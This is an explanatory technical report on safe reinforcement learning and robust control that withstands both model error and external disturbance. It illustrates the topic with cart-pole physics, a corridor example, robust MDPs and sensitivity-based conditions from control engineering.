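# Safe reinforcement learning that withstands both model error and external disturbance

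## Two ways in which a trained agent can be caught out

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must keep to, such as a minimum distance from a wall. Engineers often train such an agent on a model of the system, typically a computer simulation, because mistakes on a real robot are expensive. The agent can then fail on the real system for two reasons. The model may be inaccurate, for example because the real robot weighs more than the simulated one. Or something that the model leaves out, such as a gust of wind, may push the robot while it works. A robot outdoors has to cope with both at once, and protecting it against one does not obviously protect it against the other.

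### The cart and the pole

A standard exercise contains all the parts of the problem. A cart rolls along a straight track and carries a pole on a hinge. The pole starts almost upright, and the agent has to keep it from falling by pushing the cart left or right. In the widely used version documented in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* is a push of fixed strength to the left or right. The *reward* is 1 for every time step. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

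Such a problem is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states, the actions, a reward function and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

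In MathWorks' *Derive Equations of Motion and Simulate Cart-Pole System*, a worked example from the maker of the MATLAB software, a small lean in the pole doubles about every 0.17 seconds if nothing moves the cart. OCaml's *package fehu*, a code library that reproduces the exercise, uses a step length of 0.02 seconds, which gives the agent fewer than nine decisions before the lean doubles.

### Where a wrong mass enters, and where a gust enters

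Write sₜ for the state at step t and aₜ for the action. The real system then follows

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + wₜ

or, in words, next state = f(state, action; parameters) + disturbance. The function f is the physics. The letter θ stands for the parameters: the two masses, the pole's length, the friction. The last term, wₜ, is the *disturbance*, an outside input that the agent does not choose and that can change at every step. The *nominal model* is the version on which the agent trains, with a guess θ̂ in place of θ and often no disturbance at all. *Model error* is the difference between the nominal model and the real system. In the simplest case it is just the gap between θ̂ and θ, though f itself may also lack some piece of physics, such as air drag.

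In MathWorks' equations, model error can enter through the pole's mass, which multiplies several terms, and external disturbance through a sideways force on the pole, which is a separate input. For a frictionless 1 kg cart and a uniform pole one metre long, the equations give the angular accelerations below, in radians per second squared. The pole is momentarily at rest in every row. The middle column is for the pole mass that the agent trained on, and the right-hand column is for a real pole with twice that mass.

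| Situation | Pole of 0.1 kg | Pole of 0.2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, no push, calm air | 0 | 0 |
| Upright, agent pushes the cart with 10 newtons | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Leaning at 12 degrees, no push | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Upright, no push, gust of 0.2 newtons on the pole | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The wrong mass makes no difference while the pole is upright and the agent leaves the cart alone. Once the agent pushes the cart or the pole leans, the heavy pole responds a little less to the cart and falls a little faster, and in this example both effects make balancing harder. The effect of a parameter therefore depends on the state and the action. The gust, by contrast, moves the pole even when it is upright and the agent does nothing. In one time step, it adds a disturbance wₜ of about 0.06 radians per second to the angular velocity of the light pole.

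The last row also somewhat blurs the separation between model error and disturbance, since the same gust moves the heavy pole only half as much. A designer who states a bound on wₜ must calculate it for the lightest possible pole. For this reason, some writers put the disturbance inside the function. In their review *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write the next state as f(state, input, noise) and split f into a nominal part, which holds prior knowledge, and an unknown part.

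The two threats differ more clearly in how they change over time. The mass of a pole stays the same from one step to the next, or changes slowly, so the agent can learn it from the way the pole responds. Brunke and colleagues give an example of a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flying without wind, whose controller assumed a mass and a moment of inertia 50 per cent too high. The controller expected full thrust to produce a shallow path, and the drone quickly broke its position limit. A second controller started from the same wrong model but corrected it with recorded flight data, and it kept the drone inside the limit. A gust of wind, by contrast, may be little help in predicting the next one. A disturbance may even depend on what the agent does, as when it comes from another driver or from an *adversary*, a fictitious opponent that designers use to pick the worst allowed push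 at each step.

The review contrasts two long-established ways of handling an uncertain parameter in control engineering. Adaptive control estimates the parameter during operation and adjusts the controller to match. Robust control uses a single controller, fixed in advance, that has to work for every value within a stated bound. Unlike robust control, adaptive control can exploit the fact that a parameter such as mass stays constant, although its estimate may not converge to the true value.

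Published papers draw the line between model error and disturbance in different places. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) takes a view from robust control that counts model mismatch, sensor noise and outside pushes as disturbances. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) uses "model uncertainty" to cover both unknown disturbances and modelling errors. Grouping the two is sound because an agent that withstands every disturbance up to a certain size also withstands any model error whose effect never exceeds that size. But treating model error as a disturbance can make the design more cautious than necessary. In the calm rows of the table, the doubled mass changes the acceleration by between zero and about 0.35. A designer who treats that change as a disturbance that can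 vary freely has to assume the largest value at every step, in the worst direction, even though a real pole's mass is constant. In some problems, this assumption alone makes a solvable task unsolvable.

### What counts as safe, and against what

*Stepwise safety* requires a limit to hold at every state the system visits. If h(s) is a function that is zero or positive whenever the state s is within the limit, the requirement is h(sₜ) ≥ 0 for every t. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a suite of simulated test problems, also uses constraints on every step, and a user can limit the agent's actions as well as the state.

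This kind of safety requires more than being within the limit now. A pole that leans at 11 degrees and is falling at 2 radians per second is inside the limit of 12 degrees, but the next time step carries it about two degrees further whatever the cart does. The agent must therefore stay in states from which it can avoid a violation forever. A set of such states is a *robust invariant set* if some policy can keep the system in it under all allowed errors and disturbances. This set is usually smaller than the set of states currently within the limit.

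*Cumulative safety* is a looser requirement. Each step incurs a cost c(s, a), and the expected total cost of an episode has to stay within a budget B:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ B

An MDP in which the agent maximises reward subject to such a budget is a *constrained MDP*, which Queeney and Benosman call the most popular approach to safety in reinforcement learning. The budget applies to an average over episodes, so it allows rare disasters. Suppose each step with the pole down incurs a cost of 1, the episode continues after a fall, and there is no discount. A policy that drops the pole in one episode out of a hundred, and then leaves it down for 400 steps, has an expected cost of 4, so it meets a budget of 5 but fails the stepwise requirement. Brunke and colleagues accordingly put guarantees on expected total cost in the lowest of their three levels of safety, below constraints that hold with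 a stated probability at each step and constraints that always hold. A budget suits harms that add up, such as wear on a gearbox, but is a poor fit for a collision.

The designer must also specify the conditions under which a safety requirement has to hold. *Worst-case robustness* means that the policy has to do well under the least favourable member of an *uncertainty set*, the set of models or next-state distributions that the designer allows for. In a *robust MDP*, the agent maximises its reward assuming that the worst model in the set is the true one. *Average-case robustness* uses a distribution over models instead of the worst model. The usual method is *domain randomization*, in which the designer draws physical parameters at random during training, such as a new pole mass for each episode, and the agent maximises its average reward over the draws.

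Average and worst-case performance can rank policies in opposite orders. Imagine ten possible pole masses, all equally likely. One policy balances nine of the poles for the full 500 steps and drops the tenth after 50, for an average of 455. Another lasts 400 steps with every pole. The first policy is better on average, but the second is better in the worst case. If a fall means a crash, the first policy's higher average does little to make up for its early failure on the tenth pole. Queeney and Benosman say that domain randomization works well in practice but lacks robustness guarantees. Brunke and colleagues say that worst-case design usually performs poorly because the agent is always preparing for conditions that seldom occur. Its guarantee also depends on how well the uncertainty set is chosen, and the same review lists checking such bounds before a robot starts work as an open problem.

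Whether data can shrink the set depends on what the agent is allowed to do after training. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns. Queeney and Benosman separate it from the irreducible uncertainty about the environment that the agent will meet at deployment. Uncertainty about the pole's mass is epistemic if the agent keeps learning on the real cart, but irreducible if its policy is frozen before delivery.

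### Two meanings of "dual robustness"

Li and colleagues use "dual" to mean that a policy's reward and safety both hold up against disturbances, which they pursue through a game between the agent and an opponent. "Dual" can also mean that the policy keeps its guarantee against two threats, model error and disturbance. This report uses the second sense and calls it *joint robustness* from now on, meaning that the guarantee holds when model error and disturbance are both present, each anywhere within its stated bound. The two senses can overlap because Li and colleagues class model mismatch as a disturbance. A policy that is robust in their sense therefore also copes with an incorrect mass in the model, provided that the effect of this error is never larger than what the opponent is allowed to do.

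### The question

Let Θ be the set of parameter values the designer allows for, and W the set of disturbances that can occur at any one step. Θ includes the nominal value θ̂, and W includes "no disturbance". Suppose one policy keeps the system within its limits for every θ in Θ when the air is calm, and another does so for every sequence of gusts from W when the nominal model is exactly right. Is there a single policy that keeps the system within its limits for every combination of θ in Θ and gust sequence from W?

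The reverse implication is trivial, because the cases that a jointly robust policy has to handle include calm air and a correct model. The forward implication needs an argument, because each of the two policies may rely on a margin that the other threat uses up. If a wrong mass alone lets the pole swing to 8 degrees and gusts alone let it swing to 7, the two together may take it past 12. The agent is allowed to learn the mass as it goes, but gusts interfere with that too. When the cart is under a full push, a steady force of about 0.024 newtons on the pole, roughly the weight of a small coin, slows the pole's response as much as doubling its mass would. In that one step, the agent could not tell from the pole's movement alone which had happened.

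Even if such a policy exists, finding it can be far harder than ordinary training, because the designer has to search for a policy that is good against the worst combination of a model and a whole sequence of disturbances. Brunke and colleagues note that practical versions of the robust MDP typically restrict the uncertainty set to certain classes of models to keep the problem tractable.

Requiring joint robustness can also reduce reward. Every jointly robust policy is also robust to each threat alone, so on any given system the best jointly robust policy cannot earn more than the best policy robust to just one threat. How much less it earns is an open question. The standard cart-pole reward hides the loss because it only rewards keeping the pole up. A reward for carrying the pole quickly to the far end of the track would reveal the loss, because a cart that has to allow for a heavier pole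 and for a gust at any moment may have to accelerate more gently and so arrive later.

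## A one-dimensional system that can survive either threat but not both

A system with a single state variable is enough to show that a policy can withstand model error alone and disturbance alone while no policy withstands the two together. The example and its arithmetic are the author's own. Let x be a drone's sideways distance from the middle line of a corridor, in units that put the walls at −1 and 1. At each step the agent applies a correction u, and the next position is

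x′ = (1 + δ)x + u + w

In the nominal model, δ and w are both zero, so the drone stays where it is unless the agent moves it. The model error δ lies between −0.6 and 0.6 and multiplies the position, so its effect is largest near the walls and zero on the middle line. The disturbance w has the same range, but its effect is the same everywhere. The drone starts at x = 0. The agent measures x exactly and can choose u of any size, and an adversary picks δ and w after seeing u. The agent must satisfy stepwise safety, which means |x| ≤ 1 at every step.

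### Either threat alone, then both

The policy u = −x copes with either threat alone. It would return the drone to the middle line in one step if the nominal model were right. With model error but calm air, the next position is δx, so the drone's distance from the line shrinks by at least 40 per cent each step. With a correct model and gusts, the next position is w, which is never more than 0.6 from the line.

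With both threats, the next position is δx + w, which can be as far as 0.6|x| + 0.6 from the middle. Starting from zero, the adversary can drive the drone to 0.6, then to 0.96, then to 1.176, which is past the wall.

A cleverer policy does not help as long as δ can change at every step. After the agent chooses u, the possible next positions fill an interval centred on x + u with a half-width of 0.6|x| + 0.6. The agent can move the centre of this interval but cannot narrow it, so one end is always at least a half-width from zero, and the adversary picks that end. Memory does not help either, because the last value of δ does not limit the next one.

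### How much of each threat the agent can take

Now let e be the bound on the model error and d the bound on the disturbance. From a distance r, the adversary can force the drone to a distance of at least er + d, and the policy u = −x ensures that it goes no further. The agent can therefore hold the drone between −r and r for ever only if er + d ≤ r. For e below 1, the smallest r that satisfies this is d/(1 − e). The interval from −r to r is then the smallest robust invariant set, and it fits between the walls when

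e + d ≤ 1

If the sum is larger, the adversary can force the distance past 1 in finitely many steps. The one exception is d = 0, because a drone that starts exactly on the middle line of a calm corridor stays there whatever δ is. In the example the sum is 1.2, and the agent would need a corridor with a half-width of 1.5.

A designer can reach the same conclusion by working backwards from the walls, a common way to look for robust invariant sets in larger systems. The agent is sure to stay inside for one more step only if 0.6|x| + 0.6 ≤ 1, so |x| must be at most 0.667. To be sure of two steps, it must be certain to land in that smaller interval after the first, which requires |x| ≤ 0.111. No position guarantees three steps. If the set stops shrinking before it becomes empty, it is the largest robust invariant set. With an error bound of 0.3 and a disturbance bound of 0.5, the procedure removes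 nothing, so the whole corridor is robustly invariant.

Model error and disturbance thus use up the same safety margin. If only one is present, the drone is safe from any starting point in the corridor as long as the bound on that threat is at most 1. When both are present, their bounds must sum to at most 1. The safe pairs of bounds therefore form a triangle that covers half of the square in which each bound is at most 1.

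### When the model error stays the same

Now suppose δ is constant, like a real mass. The adversary must choose it before the first step but can still vary w freely. The policy u = −x still fails, because a constant δ of 0.6 and a constant w of 0.6 together produce the same sequence as before, 0.6, 0.96 and 1.176. An agent that remembers earlier steps can do better.

After each step, the agent knows x, u and x′, so it can calculate δx + w. It knows only that w is at most 0.6 in size, so δx must lie within 0.6 of the calculated number. Dividing by x gives an interval of possible values for δ. The agent keeps only the values consistent with every step so far. The range of remaining values starts as −0.6 to 0.6 and can only shrink.

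Let D be the current width of the interval and m its midpoint. The agent acts as if m were the true error and applies u = −(1 + m)x. The next position is (δ − m)x + w, which is at most (D/2)|x| + 0.6 from x = 0. With this policy the drone never goes beyond 0.96.

The proof uses the fact that the product D|x| never exceeds 0.72. The product starts at zero. If it is at most 0.72 at some step, the next distance is at most 0.36 + 0.6 = 0.96. If the new distance is 0.6 or less, the new product is at most 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, because D never exceeds 1.2. If the new distance is more than 0.6, the disturbance alone cannot have carried the drone that far, so the agent learns on which side of m the true δ lies. This at least halves the interval, to a width of at most 0.6, and the new product is at most 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.576. The bound therefore holds at every step.

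The agent therefore learns about δ from large excursions. Suppose the true δ is 0.3 and every gust is 0.6. The first gust takes the drone to 0.6, and the agent learns nothing, because δ has no effect at x = 0. The next step takes the drone to 0.78. An allowed gust could do that only if δ is at least 0.3, so the interval for δ shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.6, and the next position cannot be further out than 0.717. If δ is 0.6, the same two gusts take the drone to 0.96, but the agent then knows δ exactly and never lets the drone past 0.6 again.

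No policy can improve on 0.96, because the adversary can always force the first two moves. The same proof works for any e up to 1 and gives a greatest distance of d(1 + e), so the condition for joint robustness becomes

d(1 + e) ≤ 1

With an error bound of 0.6, the agent can now withstand disturbances of up to 0.625, compared with 0.4 when δ varies freely. Even with learning, an agent facing a disturbance bound of 0.8 can survive either threat alone but not both, because the adversary can force the drone to 1.28 before the agent has learned anything. The agent can survive both threats together in about 69 per cent of the square of bounds, up from 50 per cent.

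δ does not need to be constant either. Suppose it drifts by up to 0.1 per step, within its original range, and the agent widens its interval by 0.1 at each end to allow for this. If D|x| is at most 0.8, the next distance is at most 1. If that distance is 0.6 or less, the new product is at most 0.72, as before. A distance above 0.6 halves the interval to 0.6 or less, the drift widens it to at most 0.8, and the product is at most 0.8. The drone therefore stays inside the corridor, even though δ could cross its whole range in twelve steps.

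### The cost of treating model error as a disturbance

The corridor example can also be used to measure how much extra caution results from counting model error as disturbance. Suppose the error bound is 0.3 and the disturbance bound is 0.5. Inside the corridor, the error never shifts the drone by more than 0.3, so the designer can treat the model as correct and raise the disturbance bound to 0.8. The table gives the guaranteed maximum distance from the middle for a drone that starts at zero.

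| Treatment of the model error | Error 0.3, disturbance 0.5 | Error 0.6, disturbance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A constant addition to the disturbance | 0.8 | No guarantee |
| Proportional to x, free to change each step | 0.714 | No guarantee |
| Proportional to x, fixed and learned | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The constant bound gives 0.8 rather than 0.714 because it does not account for the error having less effect near the middle. If the walls stood at 0.75, a designer using 0.8 would wrongly reject a task that the policy u = −x can perform. Recalculating the bound corrects this. A drone that stays within 0.8 suffers an error of at most 0.24, so the total falls to 0.74, and further rounds approach 0.714. Recalculating cannot give 0.65, however, because that figure depends on δ being fixed, and in the right-hand column only a designer who uses this fact can guarantee anything.

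In *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Badings and Abate (2025) knowingly accept this kind of loss. They design policies for a simulated vehicle whose steering sensitivity and drag are known only to within an interval, and they let the adversary choose new values at every step. They call this conservative, but keeping the values fixed would make the model partially observable and therefore drastically harder to solve.

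### Fixed and changing uncertainty in robust MDPs

Research on robust MDPs has distinguished these two cases since 2005. Iyengar named them static and dynamic uncertainty (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2024). A static adversary has to use the same next-state probabilities every time the agent repeats an action in a given state, while a dynamic one can choose different ones each time. Iyengar was motivated by the static case. In a passage quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), he describes the real transition probabilities as fixed but impossible to estimate exactly.

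Iyengar also proved that a policy that depends only on the current state does equally well against a static and a changing adversary if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. But he added that such policies are not the best ones against a static adversary. The corridor has a similar pattern, although its uncertainty set is not rectangular, because a single δ applies at all positions. The memoryless policy u = −x does equally badly whether δ is fixed or changing, and only an agent with memory benefits when δ is fixed.

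Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), give an example in which the benefit of memory is easy to calculate. An agent repeatedly returns to a junction with two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, and the two possible models differ in which action leads to which state. An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time. An agent with memory tosses a coin once, sees where it ends up, and chooses correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed reward is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. If the adversary can instead swap the models at every visit, after seeing the state but before the agent acts, tossing a coin every time is optimal and memory doesn't help.

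The agent can do better when the model is fixed, but the designer has a harder time finding the best policy. Grand-Clément notes that this problem is NP-hard even with only two candidate models, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Suilen and colleagues explain how the problem relates to partial observability. A designer can place copies of the problem side by side, one for each candidate model, and hide from the agent which copy it is in. The agent then has to act on what its history implies about the hidden copy. This is easy in the corridor, because the two ends of the interval summarise everything the agent has learned about δ. With several unknown parameters, the set of values consistent with the agent's history can become more complicated with every observation.

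### Between fixed and free

Many real uncertainties fall between a constant and an independent choice at every step. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, use "stickiness" for how far the adversary must keep to its earlier choices. In their example, a delivery drone has a dented rotor blade that causes an unknown but fixed drift, while the wind keeps changing. They prove that the two extremes can give different optimal values when the agent cannot observe the full state, even in the kind of problem where Iyengar had found them equal.

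Lei Guo's survey of feedback control contains a formula for uncertainty that changes by chance. In *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo considers a system x′ = Ax + u + w in which A jumps between two values, with probability p at each step, and the controller cannot see the jumps. A controller can keep the average squared state bounded exactly when

(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1

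If A jumps once in a hundred steps on average, its two values can be about 10 apart. If it jumps with probability 1/2 at each step, they must be less than 2 apart. The same limit (e below 1) applies when an adversary chooses δ freely and the drone's position must stay bounded in an infinitely wide corridor, so in this case random jumps are as hard to handle as an adversary. Values of p near 1 are as easy to handle as values near 0, because a parameter that jumps at nearly every step is predictable.

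*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar range in reinforcement learning. Most adversarial training lets the opponent act at every step. The paper notes that domain randomization, which draws only once per episode, is more likely to leave the task solvable but can miss weaknesses that only a well-timed push would expose. Between the two, it places a 2024 method by Zouitine and colleagues that limits how fast an adversary can change a physical parameter, much like the drifting δ above.

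*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies time-correlated attacks in constrained MDPs, but its attacker falsifies the agent's observations without changing the physics. The attacker can change its falsification only gradually at first, and the permitted change grows with the size of the previous attack. On four tasks, the paper's training method reduced the safety cost under such attacks by a factor of up to 190.77 compared with earlier methods. Requiring correlation only removes options from the attacker, so it cannot make the worst case worse if the maximum attack size stays the same. A gain this large therefore suggests that the earlier methods fell noticeably short of true worst-case safety.

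How much mistakes made during learning matter depends on what the designer wants to guarantee. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that a learning algorithm whose losses grow more slowly than time can serve as the basis for an optimal robust policy when performance is measured by average reward over an unlimited run. Early mistakes disappear in that average. They still matter under stepwise safety, and in the corridor the agent has to survive its first two steps with no information about δ.

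### Limits on what an agent can learn in time

Guo gives a system in which, unlike in the corridor, a fixed error can be unmanageable however small the disturbance. The system is y′ = θf(y) + u + w, where f is a known function that grows like yᵇ, θ is a fixed unknown number, u is the control input and w is random Gaussian noise. Without noise, the controller can work out θ from a single informative step and cancel θf(y). If there is noise but θ is known, it can cancel the same term and leave only the noise. When θ is unknown and there is noise, the controller can estimate θ by least squares and keep the system stable if b is below 4. If b is 4 or more, every controller has a positive probability of losing control, and the state then grows faster than exponentially. This happens because the noise leaves a small error in the estimate of θ, and f magnifies that error faster than new data can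 reduce it.

The survey also covers the case in which the whole function f is unknown and the disturbance is merely bounded. The uncertainty is measured by L, roughly the steepest slope that f can have over long distances. A controller can keep the state bounded for every such f if and only if L is less than 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. If f could change at every step, L would have to be below 1, by the same argument as in the corridor. A simple controller achieves the higher limit. It finds the earlier state closest to the current one, assumes that the system will respond as it did then, and aims for the middle of the range it has visited so far.

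These results are weaker than stepwise safety because they show that the state stays bounded, but not that it stays within limits fixed in advance. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026), which considers disturbances with a known bound, defines success so that the bound on the state can even depend on the true parameters, the starting point and the disturbances that occur.

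The advantage of a fixed f also shrinks as the number of state variables grows. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) extends the problem to any number of state variables by treating it as a game between the controller and an adversary that chooses the system's responses. The critical slope is at least 1.4 with two variables, below 1.141 with 100, and below 1.02 with 1,000, which is close to the limit of 1 for a function that changes at every step. At or above the critical slope, for every controller there is some fixed f that drives the state to infinity even without a disturbance. With so many directions to move in, the adversary can keep taking the system to states where earlier observations are of little use. This result applies when f can take any shape within the slope limit. The agent has far less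 to learn when the designer knows the form of the physics and lacks only a few numbers, such as the mass of a pole.

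## Linear feedback: the exact condition for having both

The corridor condition, e + d ≤ 1, applies only to one invented system. Control theory has an exact condition for withstanding model error and disturbance together in linear systems with one input and one measured output, under a fixed linear controller. The controller must shrink disturbances by a stated factor whichever model in the uncertainty set is the true one, which is a different requirement from stepwise safety.

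### Sensitivity and its complement

A stable linear system that receives a steady sine wave settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, enlarged or reduced and shifted in time. At each frequency, one complex number captures both effects. Its magnitude gives the amplification and its angle gives the shift. Write P for this number in the nominal model, C for the controller's, and L for the product PC. The output y is the system's response to the input u plus a disturbance d, and the controller pushes back against the output:

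y = Pu + d and u = −Cy

Eliminating u gives y = d/(1 + L). The factor that multiplies d is the *sensitivity*, S = 1/(1 + L), which measures how much of a disturbance reaches the output. Its complement is T = L/(1 + L), and the two always add up to 1:

S + T = 1

Without a controller, S is 1 and the whole disturbance gets through. A very strong controller makes L large, which pushes S towards 0 and T towards 1.

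T matters because it determines how much model error can affect the loop. Suppose the real system responds with (1 + ΔW₂)P instead of P, where W₂ is the largest relative model error at each frequency and Δ can have any magnitude up to 1 and any angle. For example, an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds causes a relative error of up to 10 per cent at 1 radian per second and 100 per cent at 10.5. Model error usually grows with frequency because models tend to leave out fast effects. A second weight, W₁, sets how strongly the loop must reject disturbances. If W₁ is 5, less than a fifth of the disturbance may reach the output.

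Three conditions, each of which has to hold at every frequency, now describe the three things a designer might want:

- disturbance rejection on the nominal model: |W₁S| < 1
- stability under model error: |W₂T| < 1
- disturbance rejection under model error: |W₁S| + |W₂T| < 1

The third condition is joint robustness for this kind of demand, and control engineers call it *robust performance*.

The first condition simply restates the demand. The other two come from putting (1 + ΔW₂)L in place of L, because the denominator of the sensitivity then splits into two factors:

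1 + (1 + ΔW₂)L = (1 + L)(1 + ΔW₂T)

The real loop therefore has the sensitivity S/(1 + ΔW₂T). If |W₂T| stays below 1 at every frequency, the factor 1 + ΔW₂T cannot reach zero, and a loop that is stable on the nominal model remains stable (as long as the error does not change the system's number of unstable modes). If |W₂T| reaches 1 at some frequency, an allowed Δ makes the factor zero and the loop becomes unstable. The worst Δ for performance makes ΔW₂T a negative real number, which shrinks the factor to 1 − |W₂T|. The requirement is then |W₁S| < 1 − |W₂T|, which rearranges to the third condition, |W₁S| + |W₂T| < 1.

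Since S + T = 1, the magnitudes |S| and |T| add up to at least 1. The sum in the third condition is therefore at least the smaller of the two weights. If W₁ and W₂ are both 1 or more at the same frequency, no linear controller can satisfy the condition.

### Two demands that one controller meets separately but not together

At a frequency where W₁ = 5 and W₂ = 0.5, a controller with S = 0.1 and T = 0.9 gives a sum of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. In the worst case, the real sensitivity is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, which is still below the limit of 1/W₁ = 0.2.

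With W₂ = 1.2, the task becomes impossible, although each demand is achievable alone. A controller with S = 0.1 rejects disturbances well enough on the nominal model, and one with S = 0.3 stays stable under every allowed model error. A controller with S = 0.19 and T = 0.81 does both, since the first two products are 0.95 and 0.97. But under the worst allowed model error, its sensitivity rises to 0.19/0.028, or about 6.8. The loop remains stable but amplifies a disturbance almost sevenfold, when the requirement was to reduce it to a fifth.

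The condition also puts a price on joint robustness. Because |T| is at least 1 − |S|, the nominal sensitivity has to satisfy

|S| < (1 − W₂)/(W₁ − W₂)

when W₂ is below 1 and W₁ above it. To guarantee a fivefold reduction of disturbances, a controller needs a fivefold reduction on the nominal model if that model is perfect. It needs a ninefold reduction if the model may be 50 per cent wrong and a 41-fold reduction if the model may be 90 per cent wrong.

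Unlike the disturbance bound in the corridor, W₁ can be arbitrarily large if W₂ is below 1, because a stronger controller reduces S. However, the condition is exact only when the model error can have any angle. An uncertain mass or delay produces only some of these errors, so a controller can fail the third test and still work for every mass in the stated range.

### The waterbed effect

So far, the calculation has treated a single frequency in isolation. Usually W₁ is large at low frequencies, where a designer wants to suppress slow disturbances, and W₂ is large at high ones, where the model is poor. The two weights then need not clash at any frequency. But the designer cannot choose S freely at each frequency, because Bode's integral ties the frequencies together. It applies to any stable feedback loop in which L falls off at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency ω:

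∫ ln |S| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes in L)

The integral runs from zero to infinity. If L has no unstable modes, the right-hand side is zero, and any range of frequencies with |S| below 1 requires another with |S| above 1. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pressing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances tenfold between 0 and 1 radian per second. This contributes −2.3 to the integral, which amplification at other frequencies must offset. If the controller can spread the amplification evenly between 1 and 5 radians per second, disturbances there grow by a factor of 1.8. If it has only the range from 1 to 2, they grow tenfold. With a perfect model, it could amplify disturbances only slightly over a very wide range. Model error prevents this because a large W₂ at high frequencies forces T to be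 small there, so S is close to 1 and adds almost nothing to the integral. A less accurate model thus worsens the response to disturbances even at frequencies where the model is good.

This problem is harder for the cart and pole. The pole's lean doubles every 0.17 seconds, a growth rate of about 4 per second, so the integral must equal about 12.5. A linear controller that keeps the pole upright must therefore amplify disturbances overall, even if it suppresses none. If model error limits the controller to frequencies up to 20 radians per second, the typical amplification (the geometric mean) over that range is about 1.9. If the limit is 10 radians per second, it is 3.5.

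The model error a controller can tolerate also depends on what the sensor measures. For a cart balancing a pole whose mass sits at its tip and is a tenth of the cart's, no linear controller that measures only the cart's position can guarantee stability when the relative model error may reach 2.4 per cent at all frequencies. If the controller measures the tip's position instead, the corresponding limit is 100 per cent. Because the pole is unstable, T must be 1 at the point in the complex plane equal to the falling pole's growth rate. Measuring the cart's position also requires T to be 0 at a point only 5 per cent away. To change so abruptly, T must reach at least about 42 at some frequency, and W₂ multiplies that peak.

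### Several inputs: the distillation column

In a single loop, a controller that passes the first two tests cannot fail the third by much. Both products are below 1, so their sum is below 2, and halving both weights restores the guarantee. With several inputs and outputs, the failure can be far worse. *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) demonstrates this with a simple model of a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The top product should be 99 per cent lighter component and the bottom product 1 per cent. The controller adjusts the flow of liquid returning to the top of the column (reflux) and the flow of vapour rising from the bottom (boilup).

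Changing these two flows in opposite directions alters how much product leaves at each end of the column and has a large effect on both compositions. Changing them together has an effect about 142 times smaller. Making both products purer at once requires changing the flows together, so the controller has to command large, nearly equal adjustments.

One of their controllers inverts the nominal model to cancel this unevenness. On the nominal model, each composition reaches its target smoothly, with a time constant of 1.43 minutes. The researchers then assumed that the reflux changes by 20 per cent more than the controller commands and the boilup by 20 per cent less. When the controller tried to raise the top composition by one unit and leave the bottom one alone, both rose by about six units before settling at their targets.

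A calculation from their model shows why. To get a one-unit rise at the top, the inverse of the model gives 39.9 more units of reflux and 39.4 more of boilup, a difference of 0.5. With the 20 per cent errors, the column gets 47.9 and 31.5, a difference of 16.4. The column reacts strongly to this difference, which is now 32 times too large.

For the formal tests, Skogestad and colleagues let the input error grow from 20 per cent for slow changes to 100 per cent at about 1 radian per minute, enough to cover a delay of about a minute. They also required the controller to remove lasting errors and to amplify high-frequency disturbances by no more than a factor of two. A controller passes a test if its value in the table is below 1.

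| Adjusted flows and controller | Disturbances, nominal model | Stability under model error | Disturbances under model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux and boilup, inverse of the model | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Reflux and boilup, weaker inverse | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.29 |
| Reflux and boilup, two separate loops | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Reflux and boilup, optimised for the third test | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
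| Distillate and boilup, inverse of the model | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The first controller passes the first two tests comfortably, with values of 0.50 and 0.53, but fails the third badly, with a value of 5.78. In a single loop, the third value could not have exceeded the sum of the first two, 1.03. With a value of 5.78, the guarantee covers only input errors 5.78 times smaller than specified, or about 3.5 per cent for slow changes, and even then the response to disturbances may be 5.78 times worse than the designer asked for. The optimised controller almost passes the third test but performs somewhat worse on the nominal model.

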